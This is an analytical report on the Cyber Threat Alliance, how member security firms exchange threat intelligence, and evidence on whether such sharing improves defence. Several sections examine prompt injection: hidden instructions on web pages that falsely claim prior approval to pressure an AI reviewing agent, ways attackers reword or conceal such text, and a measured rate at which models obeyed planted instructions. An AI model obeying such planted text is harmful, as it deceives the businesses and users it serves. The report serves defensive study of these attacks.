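Whitbey (2026), who helped set up the Cyber Threat Alliance for Palo Alto Networks, writes in *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA* that security vendors guarded threat intelligence as a competitive advantage in 2014. That year Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec made a handshake agreement to share some of it. Unit 42 gives the founding date as 4 September 2014 and says the most formal arrangement between members was a common non-disclosure agreement. The alliance became a non-profit in 2017 under Michael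 Daniel, previously President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, who still runs it. Brandefense, a later member, also lists Check Point and Cisco as founders, probably because it counts the firms that set up the non-profit.

Fortinet's *WHAT IS THE CYBER THREAT ALLIANCE?* lists charter, affiliate and contributing members. Contributing members pay less and cannot sit on the board, according to a forum thread, *how threat intelligence is shared between vendors*, that quotes the alliance's terms. The Cyber Threat Alliance's *Board of Directors* lists Daniel and representatives of eight firms: AISLE, Check Point, Cisco, Fortinet, HPE, Palo Alto Networks, Rapid7 and Trellix. The newest affiliate, Ikusi (2026), joined in September. Daniel expects it to add information about Mexico and Latin America, which helps because a security firm mostly sees attacks on its own customers.

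None of the big AI developers has a seat on the alliance's board. They run many of the agents that read planted pages, and they can train their models to resist the instructions on those pages. Unless they are ordinary members of the alliance, they have to get its findings some other way. Khodayari and colleagues avoided this problem by sending their collection directly to model providers.

### Ten thousand points a day

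Members have to contribute intelligence to receive it. Jenkins (2022), in *Threat intelligence Sharing in Practice*, a talk he gave as the alliance's chief analytic officer, explains that an algorithm scores what each member submits, and members above a threshold can use everything the others have shared. The platform attaches the submitter's name to every submission, so a firm that sends in poor material damages its own reputation.

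Computerworld reported the platform's early rules for scoring observables, which are anything a product can record, such as an address or a file hash. An observable new to the platform earned five points, and each piece of context earned ten. Members had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. A firm could meet that minimum with 2,000 new observables a day if it sent no context, or about 286 if it attached three pieces of context to each. Daniel said at the time that the alliance would refine the algorithm, so today's numbers may differ.

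The context can include the malware's name, the dates a firm first and last saw the observable, and the victim's country and industry. Members send all this in STIX, over a companion protocol, TAXII, and can add ATT&CK technique labels. Members were sharing more than 3.5 million indicators a month when Jenkins wrote an opinion piece for CyberScoop (*Trust us, information sharing can work. Here’s how we’re doing it*). Palo Alto Networks later quoted the alliance's figure of about 11 million observables a month, averaging three pieces of context each.

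These rules suit attacks that, like malware, leave thousands of disposable traces. Unit 42's article lists 19 indicators. With three pieces of context each, they would have scored 665 points under the early rules, less than 7 per cent of one day's quota. They would make up about one in 580,000 of a month's observables, so an analyst at another firm would probably not notice them unless something else drew attention to them.

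Members also withhold victims' names from the platform, and some share only the indicators they have seen at several customers. Jenkins adds that some incidents produce no useful indicators. An injection that reached an assistant in a single email could easily be one of them.

### Research before publication

The alliance's Early Share programme is better suited to a finding that needs explaining. Since May 2018, members have sent each other reports and blog posts before publication, usually 24 to 72 hours ahead. Recipients keep the material private until it is published, and they can use the time to prepare protections or check the finding against their own data. Jenkins says that they often help with the research instead of trying to publish first. In his opinion piece, he counted more than 215 early shares. Dark Reading's *Cyber Threat Alliance Extends Membership to 6+ Leading Cybersecurity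 Companies* later reported more than 675. In October 2025, the alliance still advertised the same lead time.

Trinity Cyber, which inspects customers' internet traffic and removes threats as they pass, has described how it uses both channels. Brown (2026), in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, says the firm has been a member for over a year and contributes several thousand indicators a week, the kind of volume the early scoring rules would have required.

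Brown treats the indicators that Trinity Cyber receives as leads for its analysts. They look for the same addresses or files in the traffic they inspect, then investigate what the infrastructure was doing and what else happened around it. Early Share posts help them understand how an attack works and decide whether a technique deserves a closer look. Jenkins's opinion piece describes a faster process, in which members turn shared data into protections and deploy them worldwide within minutes. Both accounts can be true, since software can block a known bad address while an analyst is still working out what it was used for.

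Brown was writing on the alliance's own website, and he gives no example of a threat that his firm stopped because of another member's information. He discusses AI only as a tool for attackers.

The alliance took up attacks on AI systems in January 2025, in a joint report called *Cybersecurity in the Age of Generative AI*. Health-ISAC's announcement, *Cyber Threat Alliance Publishes 2025 Cybersecurity in the Age of AI* (2025), describes a first part on criminals' use of generative AI and a second, *Navigating Cyber Threats to GenAI Systems*, on threats to the AI tools themselves. Its general message is that generative AI makes attackers more efficient, but that the established principles of cybersecurity still matter. Health-ISAC, the health sector's sharing center, took part in the working committee, so the discussion extended beyond security vendors. The report came out more than a year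 before Unit 42's article and gave members a shared account of the problem before they had many field cases to exchange.

### From detection to a customer's filter

Unit 42's finding had to go through several steps before it could protect another firm's customers, and public sources describe only some of those steps.

| Step | What is known | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Unit 42 found the pages in its telemetry and reported the scam advertisement in December 2025 | Documented, though without details of the detector |
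| Write-up | The article of March 2026 has twelve further cases and 19 indicators | Documented |
| Protection for the firm's own customers | Palo Alto Networks names its web, DNS and browser filters and Prisma AIRS, a product for securing AI systems | Documented as the firm's own statement |
| Sharing with members | Palo Alto Networks says that it shared the findings | Documented, but without the date, the format or the exact contents |
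| Conversion by other members | A blocked domain, a text signature or a behavioural rule would all be possible | Inferred |
| Release to other firms' customers | The article says that members use such intelligence to "rapidly deploy protections" | Inferred for this finding |

The quoted phrase describes what members do in general. Neither the article nor Brown's post six months later names a protection that another member built from these findings. This is weak evidence that nobody built one, because a firm that adds a few domains to a blocklist has little reason to announce it. But it means outsiders cannot tell how widely members used the findings.

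It is also unclear whether the article went through Early Share. If it did, members probably had one to three days to prepare before attackers could read about their methods. If Palo Alto Networks shared only the indicators, the other members would have learned little beyond which sites to block.

If another member did act on the scam advertisement, the quickest response would be to block the site, which would not require anyone to understand prompt injection. The member's software would read the entry from the platform and add the site to a blocklist. Its products would then refuse any connection to the site from a customer's browser or agent.

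Seven of the 19 indicators are full addresses of specific pages, scripts or payment links. A DNS filter checks only the domain name, so it must block the whole site or allow all of it. The three payment links are on Stripe and PayPal, and blocking either site would also block payments to honest sellers. Only a product that checks the full address can use those entries safely. Another indicator is a site that appears in none of the published cases, so readers of the article cannot tell what is wrong with it, though members may have received an explanation through the platform.

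An analyst would write a text signature from distinctive wording, such as the false claim that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement. The product would have to decode the page, remove invisible characters and rejoin split sentences before looking for a match. The analyst would also have to test the signature on harmless pages, since security articles quote the same phrases.

The public article makes this harder because it shows nearly all the planted instructions as screenshots. It also opens with an instruction to AI agents not to extract text from the images. This precaution is sensible because security firms increasingly use language models to process reports, and a live injection in a report could hijack the recipient's tools. But it means software can copy the domains from the article and not the text of the attack. Members could solve this by exchanging the text in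 encoded form, with a warning label that their software checks before passing the contents to any model.

A behavioural rule would apply regardless of the site or the wording. For example, an advertising platform could hold back any approval that its reviewing agent gives to a page containing hidden text addressed to AI systems. Such a rule needs a product that monitors what the agent reads and does next. Unit 42 argues that detectors should move in this direction by judging a prompt's intent and visibility and connecting behaviour across several sources of telemetry. However, it did not observe any agents obeying the instructions, so its finding can suggest a behavioural rule but provides no examples for testing it.

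### Sharing an attack made of ordinary words

An indicator of compromise works best when it identifies something the attacker cannot easily do without. The essential part of a prompt injection is an instruction in ordinary language, which the attacker can rewrite in seconds. The times in this table are rough estimates, except for the figure of minutes for automated sharing, which is Jenkins's claim.

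| What members share | How soon a product can use it | How an attacker can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain or page address | Minutes | Move the page to a new domain |
| Payment link | Minutes, if the product sees full addresses | Open another payment account |
| Recurring wording | Hours or days, for writing and testing a signature | Reword the instruction |
| Technique label | Weeks, if the product has no check for that technique | Hide or phrase the instruction another way |
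| Behavioural pattern | Weeks or months, if the product does not yet monitor agents | Find another action that achieves the same goal |

In his talk, Jenkins similarly classes indicators as technical information for immediate use and attackers' techniques as operational information for medium-term decisions. He complains that people lump them together as "cyber threat information", although they have different audiences and only some suit automation.

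Domains are the easiest indicators to share, but also the easiest for attackers to replace. Zscaler later linked the running-shoe page on Unit 42's list to nine other sites, which would have stayed up if only that one had been blocked. Domain indicators last longest for personal sites whose owners don't try to avoid detection, but most of the instructions on those sites are pranks or attempts to deter scrapers. Domain indicators don't help against an instruction in an email, and they help little against one in a product review, because no firm will block a large shop over one customer's comment. Payment links may be more useful than one would expect from their number, because a criminal who wants money needs an account to receive it, and opening a new account is probably harder than registering a domain.

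When wording recurs, one signature can catch the same instruction on a site nobody has reported, or in a CV or a shared document. Fifty-four templates cover most of Khodayari and colleagues' collection, which suggests that many people copy their instructions. But a signature would mainly stop these copyists, because an attacker who expects it can ask a language model for a hundred rewordings, which costs much less than buying a hundred domains.

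Technique labels last longer, but a product cannot block them directly. If a member learns that attackers are using page styling to hide instructions, its engineers still have to write a check that detects hidden text without flagging honest sites. Jenkins also warns that automated processes often ignore the context that members share, so a label may have no effect. The labels he describes come from ATT&CK, but for planted instructions, members would need the labels in ATLAS or an agreed list of their own. Otherwise they would repeat the confusion between Forcepoint and Unit 42, which use "denial of service" for different attacks.

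Behavioural patterns are the hardest for an attacker to change because they follow from what the attacker wants. Someone trying to steal money through a shopping agent has to make it pay, so a rule that stops the agent from paying anyone the user has not approved will work whatever the attack's wording, language or site. But the rule also interrupts legitimate tasks. If a user asks the agent to find and buy the cheapest cable, it may well choose a seller the user has never heard of, and the rule would then block the purchase.

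Such a pattern is also hard to send from one firm to another. Trinity Cyber inspects traffic, so it can see a page on its way to an agent but may not see the agent later decide to open a file. A browser company may see both. Each firm would have to build its own version of the rule from a written description, and Early Share suits that better than a feed of observables. Jenkins says more generally that trust and collaboration between people need to supplement automation, and that these are hard to scale.

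An older post, Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance*, proposes sharing the attacker's whole sequence of steps, which it calls a playbook, so that an attacker who gets past one control still faces the next. For the scam advertisement, the playbook would include the site, the hidden claim of prior approval, the pressure on the reviewing agent and the separate checkout page. The attacker could replace the site within an hour and still fail at the agent's approval or at the payment. This seems the best approach for planted instructions, since each trace is weak evidence on its own, but it requires more work from the firm that writes the report and the firms that use it.

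### Indicators for models and data

Attacks on the AI supply chain leave more traditional traces. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a review by Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange (2026), proposes that a store of threat intelligence for AI include indicators for what developers download or train on, such as model files, the repositories that host them, suspicious model weights, unusual patterns in data sets and altered training scripts.

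Malicious model files are the most practical of these. Some common formats can run code when a developer loads the model, so a file that appears to contain only weights can install malware. Krawczyk and colleagues cite examples from the security firm ReversingLabs, which found such files in two repositories on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The indicators are the repository names, four file hashes and one internet address. Alliance members could exchange these now, since the platform handles files, hashes and addresses.

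A second example, from the security firm NSFOCUS, shows why a recipient should check such lists before blocking anything. It contains four addresses linked to nine malicious models from one user. Two have no recorded attacks and belong to an education and research network in Sri Lanka and a research institute in South Korea. The latest recorded attack from a third was in 2019. Blocking all four might inconvenience researchers without stopping any attackers.

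Exact matching has a familiar weakness. A cryptographic hash changes completely if an attacker alters one byte of the file, so the old indicator no longer matches. Krawczyk and colleagues therefore review methods that look for similar files as well as identical ones:

- Fuzzy hashing produces a short digest that stays partly the same when most of the file does. Malware analysts already use methods such as TLSH and LZJD this way.
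- Deep hashing first extracts features of the model or data set, such as its weights, its architecture or the way it splits text into tokens. It then encodes them as a short string of ones and zeros, so that similar items get similar strings.
- Semantic consistency hashing is a newer variant designed to keep the strings stable when someone makes small changes to the input.

Software compares two of these strings by their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. For example, 10110010 and 10010011 differ at the third and eighth positions, so their distance is 2. The defender chooses a threshold and investigates anything closer than that to a known malicious item. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also raises more false alarms. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest combining fast lookups of hashes and repository names with a similarity search for items that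 have changed.

They do not test any of this on malicious models, and they leave the design and testing of AI-specific indicators to future work. One difficulty is that an attacker who wants people to download a poisoned model will probably start from a popular one and change as little as possible. The poisoned copy will then be very similar to the original and to thousands of harmless adaptations of it, so similarity to a known bad file would be poor evidence. The defender would have to look for the particular change that the attacker made.

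The review is less useful on planted instructions. Its section on indicators covers models, data sets and scripts, while its section on prompt injection lists collections of example prompts and relies on ratings by the security firm HiddenLayer. Of the eleven collections it rated, HiddenLayer recommends four, advises caution with two and rejects five. One of the rejected collections has 602,000 prompts but no labels to separate attacks from harmless text. A firm that trained a detector on the largest collection would therefore get poor results. For web pages, the labelled collection from Khodayari and colleagues is probably a better starting point.

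Similarity matching could still help when an attacker changes the wording. A product that used Khodayari and colleagues' word-overlap rule for grouping templates would catch a copy with a new name or payment amount, which an exact signature would miss. To catch a complete rewording, the product would have to compare meanings, and it would then also flag many of the articles that security firms write to warn each other about the attack.

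## Evidence on whether sharing threat intelligence improves defence

Every security firm gains from other firms' findings, but each has to pay for its own, and sharing them may help a competitor. If a firm can read everyone else's contributions without making any, its cheapest option is to contribute nothing, which economists call free-riding.

### Why firms hold back

Suppose ten firms have one finding each. Sharing a finding costs a firm $100, and the finding is worth $20 to each of the other nine. If all ten share, each firm spends $100, receives findings worth $180 and gains $80. But if one firm withholds its finding while the others share, it still receives $180 and saves the $100. Every firm has the same incentive to withhold, so sharing may soon stop.

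Under a contribution rule, such as the Cyber Threat Alliance's minimum score, a firm that shares nothing receives nothing, so it gives up $80 by holding back. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, cite the alliance as an example of this kind of exchange. They point out that it produces a club good, which benefits only members, and that many organisations have too little data to qualify. A small hospital with an AI assistant would benefit only if its security supplier were a member.

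The rule also lets firms choose which findings they share. A firm can meet a score based on volume by sharing indicators that are easy to collect, and keep the most valuable ones for its own customers.

Firms that sell intelligence have a stronger incentive to withhold it. When two banks exchange a malicious address, both lose less to fraud, and few people choose a bank for its blocklist. But a security firm that shares the address with a rival gives away part of its product. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, found that high-end vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, which would be hard to justify if a competitor offered the same data. This secrecy harms customers. Earlier research cited by Bouwman and colleagues found that anti-phishing companies missed many of the sites targeting their own customers while competitors were finding them.

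### What low overlap can mean

Most research on the value of sharing compares threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators. It relies on four measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of all the indicators that belong in a feed that the feed actually contains.
- **Overlap** is the share of one feed's indicators that another feed also contains. For feeds A and B it is |A ∩ B| / |A|, so the result depends on which feed is in the denominator.
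- **Latency** is the delay between an indicator's first appearance in any feed and its appearance in the feed under study. Absolute latency runs from the start of the attack, which researchers can usually only estimate.
- **The false-positive rate**, as used for feeds, is the share of a feed's entries that do not belong there. (Statisticians normally divide by the number of harmless items instead.)

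Low overlap is easy to misread. In this invented example, two firms each list 100 malicious addresses and have one address in common.

| | Firms that specialise | A very large threat |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious addresses in existence | 200 | 10,000 |
| What the firms monitor | One monitors banks, the other hospitals | Each sees a random sample of everything |
| Coverage of each firm | 50% | 1% |
| Coverage of the pooled list | 99.5% | 1.99% |

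In both cases, the overlap is 1 per cent and pooling nearly doubles coverage, but the pooled list misses one malicious address in the first case and 9,801 in the second. A researcher needs an independent estimate of how many malicious addresses exist to tell the cases apart.

### Free and low-priced feeds

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight feeds of file hashes, using data from December 2017 to July 2018. The sources included public blocklists, low-priced services and Facebook ThreatExchange, a closed platform where hundreds of companies share data.

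Most indicators appeared in only one feed. This was true of 73 per cent of the addresses listed for scanning the internet, 88 per cent of those listed for guessing passwords, and over 97 per cent of indicators in the categories for malware, botnets, exploits and spam. Data from 2016 for 43 of the feeds showed much the same pattern.

A network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses that records whoever contacts them, provided an independent estimate of scanning. It recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months, and all the scan feeds together listed less than 2 per cent of them. The feeds still listed only about 10 per cent of the scanners that contacted over 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day. This result is much closer to the second column of the table than to the first. However, scanning may be an extreme case, since any infected home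 device can do it and many of the missing addresses may matter little.

Li and colleagues think specialisation also plays a part, because different methods of collection catch different attacks and attackers do not target everyone equally.

Most scan feeds had a median delay of one to three days behind the telescope, and one was almost nine days behind. Large feeds were not reliably faster than small ones. The team checked for false positives by looking for entries that were clearly wrong or would cause disruption. They found addresses that were unreachable on the public internet in 33 of the 47 feeds, and addresses belonging to popular websites in 21. These websites included GitHub and Dropbox, so a company that automatically blocked every entry could have cut its own staff off from them. The checks give only a minimum number of false positives, since they would miss a harmless but obscure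 address.

Of the sources in the study, ThreatExchange is the most like the alliance. Its malware feed held 944,257 file hashes, and over 99.99 per cent of them appeared in no other feed. More than a tenth of the addresses in one of its scan feeds appeared there before the telescope recorded them. Li and colleagues suggest that Facebook and its partners face targeted attacks that others do not see. But VirusTotal held about half of the hashes in a large sample from the malware feed, and none of its scanners had marked those files as malicious. The exchange evidently gave its members information they could not get elsewhere, but it isn't clear how much of that information was correct.

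### Expensive feeds

Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading vendors' indicators from 2013 to 2018 for 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track. The vendors' licences stop customers from passing data to researchers, so the team got access through a member who was an intern at a subscriber. On average, the vendors had only 2.8 per cent of IP addresses, 4.0 per cent of domains and 2.5 per cent of file hashes in common, which suggests that even leading vendors' coverage is incomplete.

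The team takes this as a sign of poor coverage. They had no equivalent of the telescope, so they could not rule out specialisation, but specialisation is a less convincing explanation when both vendors say they track the same groups.

When both vendors listed an indicator, the slower one listed it more than a month later on average. This is a good argument for sharing, since the faster vendor could have passed the indicator on the same day. But the average is based on only 44 indicators and excludes those that only one vendor found, where sharing would have helped most.

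Interviews with 14 professionals who use paid intelligence suggest that more data is not always better. They preferred small, selective feeds because false alarms waste analysts' time, and one company's head of security operations said a paid source had "negative value" for this reason. They worried much less about the attacks that such feeds miss. A team leader at an oil and gas company, however, favoured sharing and said information often arrived earlier from the industry's own networks than from paid vendors. This is one person's experience, but it directly compares a sharing group with paid vendors.

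### An experiment in open sharing

In March 2020 volunteers set up the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition (separate from the Cyber Threat Alliance) to collect malicious domains that exploited the pandemic. Anyone could join or download its blocklist without having to contribute. *Helping hands* is a study by researchers who joined the group and tracked the list.

More than 4,000 people and organisations signed up within three months, but few contributed. The coalition admitted 738 users to its main group for submitting indicators, but only 47 submitted any, and ten made 90 per cent of the contributions. This is roughly what the free-riding argument predicts, but the argument doesn't explain why security companies supplied most of the list for free. They probably did so because of the emergency.

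The organisers automated their checks to avoid blocking legitimate sites. A domain normally went straight onto the list if at least ten VirusTotal scanners flagged it, though the threshold was lower for submissions from some trusted companies. Only about 5 per cent of the domains that members submitted to the main group reached the list. When researchers visited 250 newly listed domains, they found only three legitimate sites, although 71 per cent were unavailable and could not be judged.

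However, ten scanners will flag the same threat only if they all already recognise it. Domains with pandemic-related words made up as much as 73 per cent of the list before the change, when it was much shorter, but only 2.6 per cent of the 46,832 domains that had appeared on it by July. The rest were mostly ordinary phishing sites, which other defenders were already handling.

The timing data support this. Existing defences, such as browser warnings and action by domain registrars, had already dealt with 58.4 per cent of all the domains by the time the coalition listed them. For pandemic-related domains, which the coalition was created to catch, Bouwman and colleagues found that the figure was only 25.1 per cent. The coalition therefore listed about three in four of these domains before the existing defences measured in the study had dealt with them.

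This is the most direct evidence that pooling can help, and it suggests that the benefit is greatest when a threat is new. But it measures only potential protection, because an early listing protects people only if their software uses the list and they would otherwise have visited the site.

### Whether AI can make sharing cheaper

Firms may also share little because preparing intelligence is hard work. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which 67 per cent of security vendors analysed threats but only 17 per cent shared intelligence, though free-riding could also explain this gap. In the paper's own survey of 18 practitioners from five organisations, 17 found it difficult to share intelligence without exposing private information. Thirteen relied on manual analysis, and only three used language models.

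The team also reviewed 123 research papers and found only 16 on producing and sharing intelligence, compared with 71 on using it. To see whether AI could help, they tested three language models on four steps of the work:

| Step | What the models did well | What an analyst still has to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Find indicators in records of malware activity | 51 to 78 per cent of the reported indicators were correct, compared with 41 per cent for the better of two simple rules | The models found only 25 to 31 per cent of the indicators, while the rule found them all |
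| Label the attacker's techniques | They did much better than a standard set of detection rules | They asserted some techniques that the evidence did not support |
| Remove details that identify the victim | With privacy as the priority, they missed at most three of 92 | One model also removed 50 harmless details; with usefulness as the priority, two models missed eight and ten |
| Write the findings in STIX | Every file was valid | One model asserted 73 links between items, of which 38 were correct |

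These tools could reduce the work of sharing, but their errors would spread to every recipient. A wrong link in a STIX file is a particular problem because software will still accept the file. Newer models may make fewer mistakes.

Lower costs would not end free-riding either. If sharing cost $10 instead of $100 in the ten-firm example, a firm that held back would still save $10. Firms would probably care less about such a small saving, but the rivalry between vendors would remain.

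### Surveys of users

Surveys of companies that use threat intelligence are weaker evidence, because the companies assess themselves and nobody compares their losses with those of similar companies that don't use it. In a 2019 Ponemon Institute survey reported by TechTarget, 85 per cent of companies considered threat intelligence important, but only 41 per cent said they used it effectively to reduce risk.

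Sponsorship is another concern. DomainTools, which sells data about internet domains, sponsored *The Evolution of Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI)* (Brown and Lee, 2019), a survey by the training organisation SANS. The choice of respondents can matter just as much. Bouwman and colleagues mention a SANS survey from that year in which respondents valued indicators more than information about attackers' methods. The survey's report attributed this to most respondents being operations analysts, who work with indicators all day.

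### What should carry over to attacks on AI systems

This evidence concerns conventional threats. It should apply almost unchanged to attacks on the software around a model, such as attempts to steal keys from LiteLLM gateways, because those attacks leave the same kinds of addresses and file hashes. Members who pool these indicators will probably find little overlap between their contributions, delays of days and some wrong entries.

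The coalition's trouble with vetting should also arise here, and it may be worse for planted instructions. Most scanners look for malware and phishing, and a personal website with a hidden command to an AI assistant contains neither. An exchange that required ten scanners to agree would probably reject most of the pages in Unit 42's article. Having an analyst check the text would work better, and is practical while there are few pages to check.

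The low coverage may not apply to public web pages. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on only about 2,000 hosts, compared with the telescope's 20.7 million scanning addresses. Even if the true number is several times higher, a few firms could plausibly find most of the pages that use familiar wording, and their pooled list would be closer to the first column of the table. Emails and private documents are different, because each firm sees only those of its own customers and nobody knows the total.

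Delay in sharing probably matters less for a blocklist of planted pages, because many of them stay up for months. It matters more for flaws in AI software, since Zenity's decoys received the first probes for one flaw within five days of its disclosure. Phrase searches of the web suggest that false positives are likely to be a bigger problem for planted text than for addresses.

Model developers can also spread the benefits of shared intelligence more widely than security firms can. When a firm shares a malicious domain, each recipient has to block it for its own customers. If a developer receives a planted instruction and trains its model to resist similar ones, everyone who uses the new model benefits, whether or not their security supplier shares anything. Sharing with even one developer could therefore turn a club good into something closer to a public good, which is a strong reason to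 include developers in the exchange.

### A study that would settle the question

*Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence*, by Jin, Kim and colleagues, notes that few empirical studies examine how effective cyber threat intelligence is against attacks. The missing measurement is how long after a threat is first seen a customer's product blocks it, for both members and non-members of an exchange.

Researchers could install products from both groups on test machines and have an AI agent on each machine visit copies of newly found pages every hour. The alliance's platform could supply the time of the first report. If a product hasn't blocked a page by the end of the study, the researchers should count it as still unprotected, because excluding it would make slow firms appear faster than they are.

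A plain comparison of members with non-members would be misleading, because firms that join may be better at detection anyway. The researchers should therefore also test findings that nobody shared through the alliance. These median times are invented:

| | Shared findings | Findings not shared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 2 days | 9 days | 7 days sooner |
| Non-members | 12 days | 14 days | 2 days sooner |

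Members block shared findings ten days faster than non-members do, but they also block unshared findings five days faster. Non-members block shared findings two days sooner than unshared ones, perhaps because those threats are easier to recognise, while members block them seven days sooner. Subtracting the two days from the seven gives an estimated benefit of five days from sharing. The estimate assumes that, without sharing, the difference between the two kinds of finding would have been the same for both groups.

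A randomised test would need fewer assumptions. The alliance could randomly choose the lead time for each early report, within the usual 24 to 72 hours, and researchers would then count how many members' products blocked the threat at publication. No customer would wait longer than under current practice. The test would measure only the value of extra notice, not the whole value of membership.

For planted instructions, the study would also need a stricter definition of protection than whether a domain is blocked. The agent should visit a copy of the attack page at a new address and another with different wording. It should also visit harmless pages that quote the attack, so that researchers can count false alarms.

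The next step is to convert the days saved into attacks prevented. If customers' agents would have encountered a page 40 times a day, five days of earlier protection would prevent 200 encounters. Models obeyed planted text 1.6 per cent of the time in Khodayari and colleagues' test. At that rate, the agents would have obeyed about three instructions, some of which would have done no damage.

The study would need the alliance's cooperation and vendors' permission to publish results about their products, and some of those results would be unfavourable. Finding enough attacks on AI systems could take years, since Unit 42's article supplied only 19 indicators. Researchers could begin with conventional threats and add planted instructions as members report them.
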